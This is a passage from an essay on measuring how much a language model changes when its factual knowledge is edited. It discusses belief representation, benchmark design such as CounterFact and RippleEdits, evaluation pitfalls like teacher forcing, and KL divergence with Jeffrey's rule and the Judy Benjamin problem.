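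Features also differ from the facts that people edit. Chalmers distinguishes judgements active at a given moment, which would be in a network's activations, from standing beliefs, which would be in its weights. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it when asleep. An autoencoder trained on activations can show what the network is processing now, whereas an edit to the weights is meant to change what the network would output whenever the subject comes up.

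According to Chalmers, most theories of mental content appeal to information, use or both to explain what makes a state a belief, such as the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A state carries information about something if it reliably occurs when that thing is present, and its use is what it causes. Weight editing tests whether states of a network meet these criteria. After researchers edited a model to place the Tower in Rome, it advised visitors to fly to Rome, which looks like the right use. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method does not seem to reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

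*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for belief representations, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees. The paper focuses on probes that read from an activation whether the model treats the sentence in its prompt as true.

- **Accuracy:** the probe should find mostly true beliefs on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
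- **Coherence:** the beliefs should be roughly consistent, should not depend on wording, and should extend to logical combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading beliefs should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. If we change the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should give worse advice about rain.

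Accuracy alone is a poor guide. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were more than 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had presumably found a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also a poor guide, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as one of "this is true". Herrmann and Levinstein also cite evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Current models may have no representation that meets all four conditions well.

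Even if a model met these conditions perfectly, we would know its belief set but not its atoms. If the model accepted $t$ and $l$, coherence would require it to accept $c$ as well, and the same probe would have to find all three. Nothing in the conditions marks $t$ and $l$ as basic and $c$ as built from them. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking at how a model represents possibilities without going through English sentences, and that might reveal such a difference. But this would be a further discovery about the model, and two models with the same beliefs could differ in which propositions are basic.

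The remaining candidates are the sentences a model assents to. They are easy to test and have the right form, since a sentence can be true or false. Short, common English sentences seem a natural place to start, although frequency in text reflects what people find worth writing down. "The Louvre is in Paris" must be common in training text, while hardly anyone writes "either the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are both in Paris or neither is". Yet Parikh's parent had good reason to treat a sentence of that second kind, "both children are home or neither is", as basic.

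There are also infinitely many sentences to count. As Chalmers notes, anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. Counting all of them would make every change the same size. A model's answer may also change when we rephrase the question. To get a usable count, someone has to choose both the sentences and their wording.

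## Counting changed facts

The measure for networks closest to Dalal's starts from a list of fact triples. A researcher turns each triple into a question about its subject and relation, asks the model before and after the edit, and counts the answers that differ. If $L$ is the list of questions, $f_0$ the original model and $f_1$ the edited one, the count is

$$N_L(f_0,f_1)=\left|\{x\in L : f_1(x)\neq f_0(x)\}\right|.$$

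Specificity is one minus the share of answers that change on a list of unrelated questions.

These questions aren't quite atoms in Dalal's sense, because an atom is only true or false and "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" has many possible answers. We could instead treat every triple as an atom. Changing the Tower's city from Paris to Rome then flips two atoms, "the Tower is in Paris" and "the Tower is in Rome". A model that replied "unknown" after the edit would flip only the first. So forgetting a fact is a smaller change than replacing it if we count triples, but an equal one if we count answers.

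### How benchmarks build their lists

CounterFact, from 2022, pairs each false fact to be inserted with ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a neighbouring subject could be the Louvre. Researchers, including Jeong and colleagues, still use these prompts.

RippleEdits also tests facts that ought to change after an edit. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark from triples in Wikidata, a public database, using only 54 "basic relations" such as mother, sibling and capital. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should state the professions of all his siblings, including the new one, and still name his mother correctly.

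The weight-editing methods of the time averaged only 38 to 66 percent on these questions. Cohen and colleagues also sampled failures, including some from a method that puts the new fact in the prompt. In at least 68 percent of them, the model gave a new wrong answer or declined to answer, rather than keeping its old answer. A plain count of changed answers can't distinguish this damage from a correct consequence of the edit, because both increase the count.

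In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. The usual neighbour score fell slightly, from 89.3 to 87.7 percent, but the most probable next token stayed the same on only 76.8 percent of the prompts. The usual test compares only the old and new objects, so it misses any change to a third answer. The next-token test probably overcounts changes, since a chat model can begin its reply with a different word and still state the same fact.

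### Which questions are on the list

Suppose two edits both change a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome. Edit A leaves its answer about the country as France, while edit B changes it to Italy. Before either edit, the model also answers yes when asked whether the Tower is in its country's capital. If the edited model's answer to this question is consistent with its answers about the city and country, edit A changes it to no, because Rome isn't the capital of France, and edit B leaves it as yes.

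| Questions on the list | Changes under edit A | Changes under edit B | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| City, country | 1 | 2 | A |
| City, in the capital or not | 2 | 1 | B |
| All three | 2 | 2 | Tie |

This repeats the Tower and Louvre example, except that the question about the capital is an ordinary quiz question and is harder to dismiss as contrived. A longer list does not settle the matter either, because asking all three questions brings back the tie.

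The list of facts also matters in real experiments. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited three models with MEMIT. The edited models preferred the new object to the correct answer in 70 to 75 percent of cases on questions about other relations of the edited subject, but in only 18 to 21 percent on questions about the edited relation for other subjects. Editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might therefore make it more likely to answer "Rome" when asked who designed the tower, while it still places the Louvre in Paris. CounterFact's neighbour prompts only test the edited relation for other subjects, so they miss most of this damage.

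A list also gives more weight to subjects with more entries. In the part of RippleEdits about popular subjects, the average subject has 115 triples in Wikidata, compared with 13 in the randomly sampled part. If we counted changes over the whole database, an edit that changed every fact about a celebrity would look about nine times as large as one that did the same to an obscure person. A developer may want this, since more people ask about celebrities, but the weights depend on how much volunteers have recorded about each subject.

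### Basic and derived facts

Edit B seems better because Rome is in Italy, but it counts as the larger change on a list that includes both city and country. The penalty grows with the number of consequences. Cohen and colleagues call the number of facts that an edit should affect its severity. In their example, moving Rome from Italy to France would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome. Minimising the count therefore favours edits that leave the model inconsistent, because a model that changed only its answer about Rome would score one change, while a model that drew every consequence correctly would score many.

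We could fix this by counting only basic facts and requiring the derived ones to follow from them, but we would then need to know which facts are basic. If the city is basic and the country is derived, edits A and B each change one basic fact, and we can reject A because it gives the wrong country.

Logicians call a version of this idea a belief base, which is a finite set of sentences that an agent holds explicitly. Abe and Bob had the same beliefs about the steel subsidy but different belief bases. Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, argue that belief bases suit documents better than belief sets do, since no document contains everything that follows from its sentences. Their system splits new sources into short factual claims and compares them with the claims in an existing document. It then lists the claims to add and the conflicts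 separately from the changes in wording. This is close to counting changed basic facts. It works because a document, unlike a network's weights, consists of sentences, although a language model still has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins.

RippleEdits gets its division from hand-written rules. For each relation, Cohen and colleagues listed the relations that depend on it. Sibling depends on mother, because changing a person's mother also changes their siblings. But mother also depends on sibling, by the rule that a person has the same mother as their sibling, so neither relation is more basic here.

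This makes some edits ambiguous. One edit in RippleEdits makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince. Prince could now have Carminowe's mother, Carminowe could have Prince's, or the two could share only a father. Cohen and colleagues say that a new sibling should leave Prince's mother unchanged. This is sensible, but it is a decision about what to hold fixed, like deciding whether Obama or Trudeau changes nationality when they become compatriots.

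We could try to get the rules from data instead. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026), Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues used a program to search DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, for regularities among its triples. One of their rules is that spouses share a citizenship, so if an edit changes the actor Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the edited model is supposed to change her husband's nationality as well. But people do not become Australian because their spouse does, even if most couples share a citizenship. Another rule links two database entries because they have the same thumbnail picture.

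Moteu Ngoli and colleagues report that editing methods do up to 24 percent worse on derived facts than on the edited facts themselves. This gap is hard to interpret when some of the derived facts don't follow from the edit. For example, a model would be marked down for still giving Hobson's husband's nationality as British, even though that answer seems reasonable.

We might do better to call a fact basic if the model has to store it, and derived if the model works it out when asked. Benchmarks usually test a derived fact by having the model complete a sentence directly, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is". Ye and colleagues instead asked recent chat models complex questions in ordinary conversation, and found that even old editing methods often led to correct answers. In conversation, the model can first recall the edited fact and then combine it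 with others to work out the answer.

However, this division would depend on the model and the prompt. A model may work out the Tower's country from its city when it can reason before answering, but recall "France" directly when it must answer in one word. The same edit would then change the country in the first test but not in the second.

### What counts as a changed answer

Even with a fixed list, a tester has to decide when an answer has changed, and this decision can matter more than the choice of editing method. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, when they tested six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. They took questions from three standard question-answering sets, kept those that the model got wrong, and edited in the right answers one at a time. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96 percent, but the average was 38.5 percent under more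 realistic testing.

Much of the difference comes from a practice called teacher forcing. Let $x$ be the question and $y^*_1, y^*_2, \dots$ the tokens of the target answer. With teacher forcing, the model's prediction for token $j$ is

$$\hat y_j=\arg\max_y\, p_\theta(y\mid x, y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{j-1}),$$

so the tester supplies the correct answer up to that point, whatever the model predicted before. A deployed model has to continue from its own output:

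$$\hat y_j=\arg\max_y\, p_\theta(y\mid x, \hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{j-1}).$$

Liu and colleagues give the example of an edit meant to change a person's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose the edit fails and the model still starts its answer with "Illinois". Under teacher forcing, this token is marked wrong and replaced with "Massachusetts" before the model predicts the next one. The model then predicts "Institute", "of" and "Technology", as it would after "Massachusetts" in almost any text. If each word is one token, the failed edit scores 75 percent.

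Yang and colleagues also varied the parts of the test separately, using 3,000 questions and the model Llama-3-8b. Success fell as the test became more realistic. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in a side memory.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, with teacher forcing | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Add a short instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
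| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| Have another model judge the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% |

In every row but the last, the tester cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. Removing this cut-off lowers the scores of all three methods more than removing teacher forcing does. Edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one repeated Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name several times. Another correctly answered "April 1st" but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

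The judging model had instructions to mark repeated answers as incorrect. This is reasonable for a chatbot, since repetition makes its answers worse to read, but the model that repeated Röntgen's name had accepted the new fact. The 38.5 percent figure therefore probably understates how many facts changed, and is better evidence of how usable the edited models are. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) now treats tests without teacher forcing as a core measure, following Yang and colleagues.

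In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to the judge because it may receive up to 512 tokens, while most target answers have fewer than five. They think this biases the result. When they scored the same edits, made with a method called AlphaEdit, in three ways, the success rate was 96 percent with teacher forcing, 78 percent when the model's own output had to match the target exactly, and 84 percent with a judge.

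Gu and colleagues also had edited models choose between the old answer and the new one. Some models that wrote the new answer in response to an open question picked the old one when given the choice. So whether a fact counts as changed can depend on the form of the question. Gu and colleagues conclude that these edits changed the output without changing what the model believes. They may be right, but a choice between two answers is also output, and they don't show that it is a better guide to belief than a written answer.

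The same decisions affect the count of unrelated facts that an edit changes. Yang and colleagues measured how well single edits to Llama-3-8b preserved other answers on CounterFact. With the usual test, ROME scored 93.1 percent and WISE 84.7 percent, so ROME made the smaller change. The order reversed with the realistic test on the same model and benchmark, where ROME scored 84.5 percent and WISE 93.1 percent.

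Some tests compare the edited model's answers with reference answers instead of the original model's answers. The original model may never have given those reference answers. Liu and colleagues checked 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers matched the reference on only about a third. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the unedited model scored 38 percent for specificity with teacher forcing, and a model edited with RLEdit scored 49 percent. Without teacher forcing, the edited model scored slightly below the original. An unedited model should get the best score on a measure of change, so these tests measure something else, perhaps a mixture of accuracy and fluency.

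### The case for a fixed public list

An engineer might accept all this and still think that a list such as Wikidata is good enough. Comparing two editing methods requires the same questions and scoring for both, not the true atoms of the network, and a public list lets anyone repeat the comparison. Using one list for everybody also removes the dependence on vocabulary, as we saw with Dalal's rule, by specifying which propositions to count.

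Liu and colleagues found some evidence for this view when they ranked ten editing methods on CounterFact and again on zsRE. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. $\tau$ was only 0.28 for one of the usual specificity scores and −0.09 for the other. But when they ranked the methods by how often the edited model kept the original's most probable next token, $\tau$ was 0.97, so the choice of dataset hardly affected which methods appeared gentlest.

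The amount of change varied between the lists much more than the order did. WISE changed the most probable next token on about 2 percent of the CounterFact prompts and 47 percent of the zsRE prompts. It came first on both lists, but only the CounterFact results suggest that it leaves a model nearly untouched. Both lists consist of short factual questions, mostly about subjects other than the edited one, so we can infer little from their agreement about a list of the edited subject's other relations, where Ye and colleagues found most of the damage from MEMIT.

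A public list also has practical drawbacks. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers typically avoid the latest models because their training data may include the test questions. Developers can also add the listed kinds of question to their editing data, which improves the score without showing that the edit spreads to other consequences.

Wikidata is also incomplete, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, and RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edit. It doesn't check, for example, that changing the capital of France leaves the population of Poland unchanged. Cohen and colleagues say such a check would be hard to build because there are so many facts and no clear way to determine automatically which ones an edit should affect. A shared list of questions makes scores comparable, but how reassuring a low count is depends on which questions are on the list. A hospital that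 corrects one drug dose in a model needs to know whether the other doses have changed, and questions about capitals and siblings don't test that.

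## Measuring the change in a model's outputs

A count of changed answers misses any change that leaves the most probable answer the same. Suppose a model splits all its probability for the Louvre's city between "Paris" and one other answer. If an edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still answers "Paris", so the count stays at zero. If the probability instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the count goes up by one, although the model has hardly changed. Comparing the probabilities themselves avoids both problems. It also seems to remove the need for a list of atoms, because a model gives a probability to every next token after any prompt.

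### KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $p$ is the old distribution and $q$ the new one, it is

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The fall from 0.95 to 0.55 gives 0.69 nats, and the fall from 0.51 to 0.49 gives 0.0008. The measure is not symmetric. $D(q\,\|\,p)$ averages the logarithm over the new probabilities, while $D(p\,\|\,q)$ averages it over the old ones and gives 0.41 nats for the first change instead of 0.69.

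A language model has a different distribution after each prompt, so someone has to choose reference prompts $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and give them weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the weights of the network before and after the edit, the average change is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,D\big(p_{\theta_1}(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_i)\big).$$

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, used a similar constraint in an early editing method, but took the divergence in the other direction. They trained a second network to predict the weight change for a given fact. The edited model had to rank the new answer first, while the total divergence on a set of other inputs had to stay below a limit, which they tightened during training. About 98 percent of the other predictions stayed the same in both fact-checking and question answering.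 The researchers wanted to preserve the probabilities as well as the answers, because other software may rely on those probabilities and would need recalibrating if they changed.

### Relabelling outcomes

KL divergence does not depend on how we label the outcomes. If we apply a permutation $\pi$ to both distributions, the sum has the same terms in a different order, so

$$D(\pi q\,\|\,\pi p)=D(q\,\|\,p).$$

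Among distances between worlds, only the drastic distance has this property, and it makes all changes equally large. KL divergence can still distinguish large changes from small ones because it compares probabilities, which differ between outcomes. It also doesn't depend on a network's internal coordinates, since two networks with the same outputs have a divergence of zero however much their weights differ.

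There is a theorem in favour of this way of measuring. If each probability $p(y)$ changes by a small amount $\delta(y)$, then

$$D(p+\delta\,\|\,p)\approx\frac12\sum_y\frac{\delta(y)^2}{p(y)}.$$

A shift of one percentage point therefore matters more for an improbable outcome. With two outcomes, going from 0.50 to 0.51 is a change of 0.0002 nats, while going from 0.01 to 0.02 is a change about twenty times as large. The corresponding measure of length is the Fisher-Rao metric, which *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) introduces as this local approximation to KL divergence. Expressing the metric in terms of the model's weights instead of its outputs gives the Fisher matrix.

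Chentsov's theorem concerns summaries that lose no relevant information. If we toss a coin 100 times to estimate its bias, the number of heads contains all the information about the bias that the full sequence does. The distance between two possible biases should then be the same whether we record the sequence or only the number. The theorem states that the Fisher-Rao metric is the only Riemannian metric (a rule that gives lengths and angles to very small changes) with this property for all such summaries, apart from the choice of unit. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) describes a version for finite sets of outcomes, such as a model's possible next tokens. Picozzi concludes that a model's behaviour has a privileged geometry even though its activations do not.

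This is an advantage over counting flips, for which nothing comparable is available. But the theorem is about very small changes, and an edit that takes the probability of "Rome" from almost 0 to almost 1 is not small. Several other measures, including both directions of KL divergence, have the same form for small changes up to a constant factor, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them for larger changes. Picozzi tested the approximation on 99 small changes to the activations of 11 models and found that the measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one.

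Being independent of labels is also a drawback, because the divergence doesn't measure how much outputs differ in meaning. Suppose that a model gives the dose of a drug as 10 mg, and that "12 mg" and "1,000 mg" are equally improbable before the edit. Moving half of the probability of "10 mg" to either of them gives the same divergence, although 1,000 mg would be a far more serious error.

### Conditioning as the smallest change

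Suppose that an agent has a probability $p(w)$ for each world $w$ and then becomes certain of a proposition $A$. Its new distribution $q$ must give all its probability to worlds where $A$ is true. For these worlds $p(w)=p(A)\,p(w\mid A)$, and so

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{w\in A}q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(A)\,p(w\mid A)}=\log\frac{1}{p(A)}+D\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid A)\big).$$

The first term is the same for every $q$ the agent could choose. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if $q=p(\cdot\mid A)$. The closest distribution to the old one is therefore the old one conditioned on $A$, so the agent excludes the worlds where $A$ is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

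In the Paris example, $t$ stands for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", $l$ for "the Louvre is in Paris" and $c$ for "either both are in Paris or neither is". Suppose the agent starts with these probabilities and learns that $t$ is false.

| World | Label with $t$ and $l$ | Label with $t$ and $c$ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Paris | true, true | true, true | 0.90 | 0 |
| Only the Tower | true, false | true, false | 0.04 | 0 |
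| Only the Louvre | false, true | false, false | 0.05 | 5/6 |
| Neither | false, false | false, true | 0.01 | 1/6 |

The worlds without the Tower had a total probability of 0.06, so the Louvre is now in Paris with probability $0.05/0.06=5/6$. The change is $\log(1/0.06)$, or 2.81 nats. An agent that became certain that the Louvre was still in Paris would change by 3.00 nats, and one that split its probability evenly between the two worlds would change by 3.11. None of these numbers depends on the vocabulary. An agent with the atoms $t$ and $c$ concludes that $c$ has a probability of 1/6, which is equivalent to a probability of 5/6 that the Louvre is in Paris.

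If we swap the last two probabilities, so that "only the Louvre" has 0.01 and "neither" has 0.05, the same calculation gives the Louvre a probability of 1/6, but the size of the change is still 2.81 nats. Whether the agent keeps its belief about the Louvre depends here on the prior probabilities, whereas under Dalal's rule it depended on choosing $c$ instead of $l$ as an atom.

This is an improvement, because an agent can have reasons for its probabilities that others can see and dispute. But the probabilities that matter are those of worlds the agent considered unlikely, and there may be little evidence about those worlds. Few texts, for example, discuss where the Louvre would be if the Tower were somewhere else. We also can't spread the prior evenly over all descriptions, because the result would again depend on the language, as Halpern and Koller's example of the colourful object showed.

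It is also unclear what the prior of a language model is. If we ask about the Tower and the Louvre separately, we learn the probabilities of $t$ and $l$, but conditioning needs the probability of each combination. We could begin a prompt with "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" and then ask about the Louvre, but the answer may depend on the wording and may not be consistent with the model's other answers.

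An edit need not make the new fact certain. If the probability of $A$ only has to become $r$, the closest distribution is

$$q(w)=r\,p(w\mid A)+(1-r)\,p(w\mid\text{not }A).$$

This is Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who discussed cases like seeing a cloth by candlelight and becoming more confident, but not certain, of its colour. The proof is similar. We can split the divergence into a part for the change in $A$, which $r$ fixes, and two parts for changes within $A$ and within "not $A$", which are zero if the agent keeps the old proportions. For example, with the first set of numbers, the rule gives the Louvre a probability of 0.85 when the probability of "not $t$" rises from 0.06 to 0.9. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) lists the agreement with conditioning and with Jeffrey's rule among the reasons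 for minimising KL divergence.

Jeong and colleagues' editing method, KLOD, in effect applies Jeffrey's rule to tokens. It trains the model until the new answer reaches a set probability, 0.85 in their main experiments, and penalises any change in the other tokens' relative probabilities. Suppose the model is asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 and "Rome" 0.01. If an edit raises "Rome" to 0.85 and the other tokens keep their proportions, "Paris" falls to 0.12 but is still the second most probable answer. That is reasonable if the edit reflects uncertain news, but perhaps not if it corrects an error.

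Ordinary fine-tuning has no such restriction and keeps raising the new answer's probability towards 1. After 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average divergence in the other tokens' relative probabilities was 0.15 with KLOD and 8.97 with LocFT-BF, KLOD's most direct fine-tuning competitor. On unrelated prompts, the divergence at the answer was 1.13 with KLOD and 10.14 with LocFT-BF.

### Which prompts to average over

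Two edits can insert the same fact but have different side effects. Edit A might hardly affect the model's predictions for encyclopaedic text but disturb those for computer code, while edit B might affect both a little.

| | Edit A | Edit B | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic prompts | 0.02 nats | 0.10 nats | A |
| Code prompts | 0.40 nats | 0.05 nats | B |
| Average with weights 90/10 | 0.058 nats | 0.095 nats | A |
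| Average with weights 50/50 | 0.21 nats | 0.075 nats | B |

The ranking of the edits changes when encyclopaedic prompts make up about 81 percent of the total. A company that runs an encyclopaedia and one that sells a coding assistant could therefore each be right to prefer a different edit. The weights given to different kinds of prompt affect the ranking, just as the choice of questions does when counting changed facts.

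Prompts have an advantage over questions because they can be any text. A developer could draw them from the requests that users send, and so wouldn't have to decide what counts as a fact. This seems the most defensible choice for a deployed product, although it gives very little weight to rare but important requests, and the requests will change over time.

Researchers have chosen quite different inputs. De Cao and colleagues used other examples from the same dataset as the edit. KLOD's training uses only the edit's own sentence and preserves the model's predictions for the words before the answer. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) uses vectors instead of text. It perturbs the vectors that represent a fact's subject or relation, treats the results as virtual neighbours of that fact, and averages over them. This covers many more inputs than a benchmark can list, but it isn't obvious how many correspond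 to anything a user could type.

An experiment by Picozzi gives some idea of how much the choice matters. Picozzi computed changes to a model's activations from four "donor" prompts, and limited the disturbance either on those prompts or on four separate reference prompts. For the same effect on the donor prompts, the second method at least halved the divergence on continuations of the reference prompts. The test used the same reference prompts that the method had protected, so it didn't measure divergence on prompts outside that set.

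### Strings and answers

The divergence also depends on which outputs count as the same outcome. Suppose a model answers "Rome" with probability 0.9 and "the city of Rome" with probability 0.1, and an edit to some other fact swaps these probabilities. The divergence is 1.76 nats if each string is a separate outcome, more than half the change in the Louvre example, but zero if the two strings count as the same answer.

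The two figures are connected. If we group the strings $y$ into answers $a$, then

$$D_{\text{strings}}=D_{\text{answers}}+\sum_a q(a)\,D\big(q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

The last term is the change in wording. It can't be negative, so grouping outcomes never increases the divergence. Picozzi compared models that divide text into different tokens by keeping only the first byte of the text that comes next. This grouping is very coarse, and the divergence fell for every pair of models. An edit that changed "Paris" to "Prague" would count as no change, because both words start with the same byte.

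Grouping strings by meaning is more sensible, but it requires a judgement about which strings state the same proposition, so the measure still depends on propositions. "Rome" and "Milan" are different answers if we group by city but the same answer if we group by country. Grouping by value can also go wrong. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, describes a multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The model first gave 0.99 to the correct option, which accepted both 98,770 and an equivalent formula. After running a correct calculation, it gave 0.99 to a wrong option, which had only the number. Both options include the same number, so grouping them by number would show no change.

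How finely we divide the outcomes matters more when we compare two actual edits than when we look for the closest distribution. Van Fraassen points out that we can find the closest distribution by minimising the divergence over the coarsest division that can express the new information, then keeping the old proportions within each part. Dividing the outcomes further doesn't change the result. But an editor can't choose a network's output distribution freely, so any real edit will change some of these proportions, and the measured divergence will include those changes only if the division is fine enough to show them.

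In practice, researchers often choose which outputs to compare based on how much computation the comparison takes. An open question has unlimited possible answers, so De Cao and colleagues compared probabilities only over a set of likely answers that a search procedure found. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), the paper on the editing method MEND, takes a single correct answer, such as "EastEnders", and compares the two models' predictions at each of its tokens. For fact-checking, the same paper uses only two outcomes, true and false. These shortcuts are reasonable, but the divergences they produce are not comparable with one another.

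### The two directions

De Cao and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues and *Beyond Local Edits* all average over the old probabilities. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), which trains a small network to replace a model's internal representation of an entity, writes the divergence the other way round. The choice can reverse which of two changes is smaller. Here are two possible side effects of an edit, each involving two continuations of an unrelated prompt:

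| Side effect | Averaged over new probabilities | Averaged over old probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in": "Paris" falls from 0.999 to 0.5, "Rome" rises from 0.001 to 0.5 | 2.76 nats | 0.69 nats |
| "The Louvre is a": "museum" rises from 0.5 to 0.999, "gallery" falls from 0.5 to 0.001 | 0.69 nats | 2.76 nats |

Averaging over the new probabilities heavily penalizes introducing an answer to which the original model gave a very low probability, while averaging over the old ones heavily penalizes losing an answer that the model used to give. Most people would say that introducing an improbable answer is worse, but the more common direction in these editing papers, which averages over the old probabilities, ranks it as the smaller change. The choice of direction matters less if the limit on the divergence is strict, since the two directions nearly agree for small changes.

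For the constraints we have considered so far, both directions of the divergence give the same closest distribution, which is the one given by Jeffrey's rule. If a proposition has to become certain, averaging over the old probabilities makes the divergence infinite, because something that used to be possible now has probability zero. But as the proposition's required probability approaches 1, the closest distribution still approaches the one given by conditioning. The two directions give different closest distributions when the new information is conditional.

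Van Fraassen's example comes from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue army, is lost in an area divided equally between Blue and Red territory. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second company area, and she assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four. Then an officer tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in its headquarters area is 3/4. Minimising the divergence averaged over the new probabilities raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 0.50 to 0.53, although the message seems to contain no information about which territory she is in.

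We can see why by splitting the divergence. Let $r$ be the old probability of Red and $s$ the new one. Let $K$ be the divergence between her new and old opinions about where in Red territory she is, and $K'$ the same divergence in the other direction. Then

$$D(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})=s\log\frac{s}{r}+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-r}+sK,$$

$$D(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})=r\log\frac{r}{s}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-s}+rK'.$$

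In the first formula, the message forces a change of size $K$, which is weighted by $s$, so Judy can make the total smaller by becoming less confident that she is in Red territory. In the second formula, the last term doesn't contain $s$, so the total is smallest when $s=r$, and the probability of Blue stays at 0.50.

The same thing can happen with a language model if we measure the change over whole texts. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains that the divergence of the changed model from the original is then a sum over tokens, averaged over the beginnings of texts that the changed model generates. Suppose we ask for a text about a famous landmark and require only that texts about the Eiffel Tower place it in Rome three times out of four. The smallest change by this measure also makes the model write about the Eiffel Tower less often. If we instead minimized the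 divergence of the original model from the changed one, the Tower would come up as often as before.

Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, prefer the second direction for cases like Judy's. In one of their examples, Sarah plans to have drinks at a hotel and learns that if it rains, she can't have them there. She shouldn't conclude that rain has become less likely. But they don't think this direction is always right. In another example, Kate thinks Henry may have robbed a jeweller but strongly doubts he could shoot anyone. When she learns that if Henry robbed the jeweller he also shot him, she sensibly becomes more confident that Henry wasn't the robber. They therefore propose a family of distances with weights for how reluctant someone is to change each probability, and suggest that picking the right rule may be an art.

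Van Fraassen's result also has defenders. As the officer's figure rises from 3/4 toward 1, the probability of Blue approaches 2/3, which van Fraassen at first took as a sign of wishful thinking. P. M. Williams pointed out to him that Judy would get the same value by conditioning on not being in Red's second company area. With the other direction, Blue stays at 1/2 for every value short of 1, then jumps to 2/3 if she conditions once the message is certain. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) also argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports van Fraassen's figure.

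There are more than two candidates. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, study a large class of measures called f-divergences. All of them lead to Jeffrey's rule when the new information is the probability of a single proposition, but they generally disagree about conditional information. Their formulas give these results for Judy:

| Measure | New probability of Blue |
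|---|---|
| KL divergence averaged over old probabilities | 0.50 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.52 |
| KL divergence averaged over new probabilities | 0.53 |
| $\chi^2$-divergence | 0.56 |

Eva and colleagues argue for the first. They reason that an agent should choose the new probabilities that it expects, by its old ones, to be the most accurate. If we score accuracy by the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, this means minimising the KL divergence averaged over the old probabilities, and no other f-divergence corresponds to a suitable score in this way. This is a good argument for an agent that wants to be accurate, but someone who deliberately edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome isn't aiming for accuracy and would need a different reason for choosing a direction.

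### Required consequences and damage

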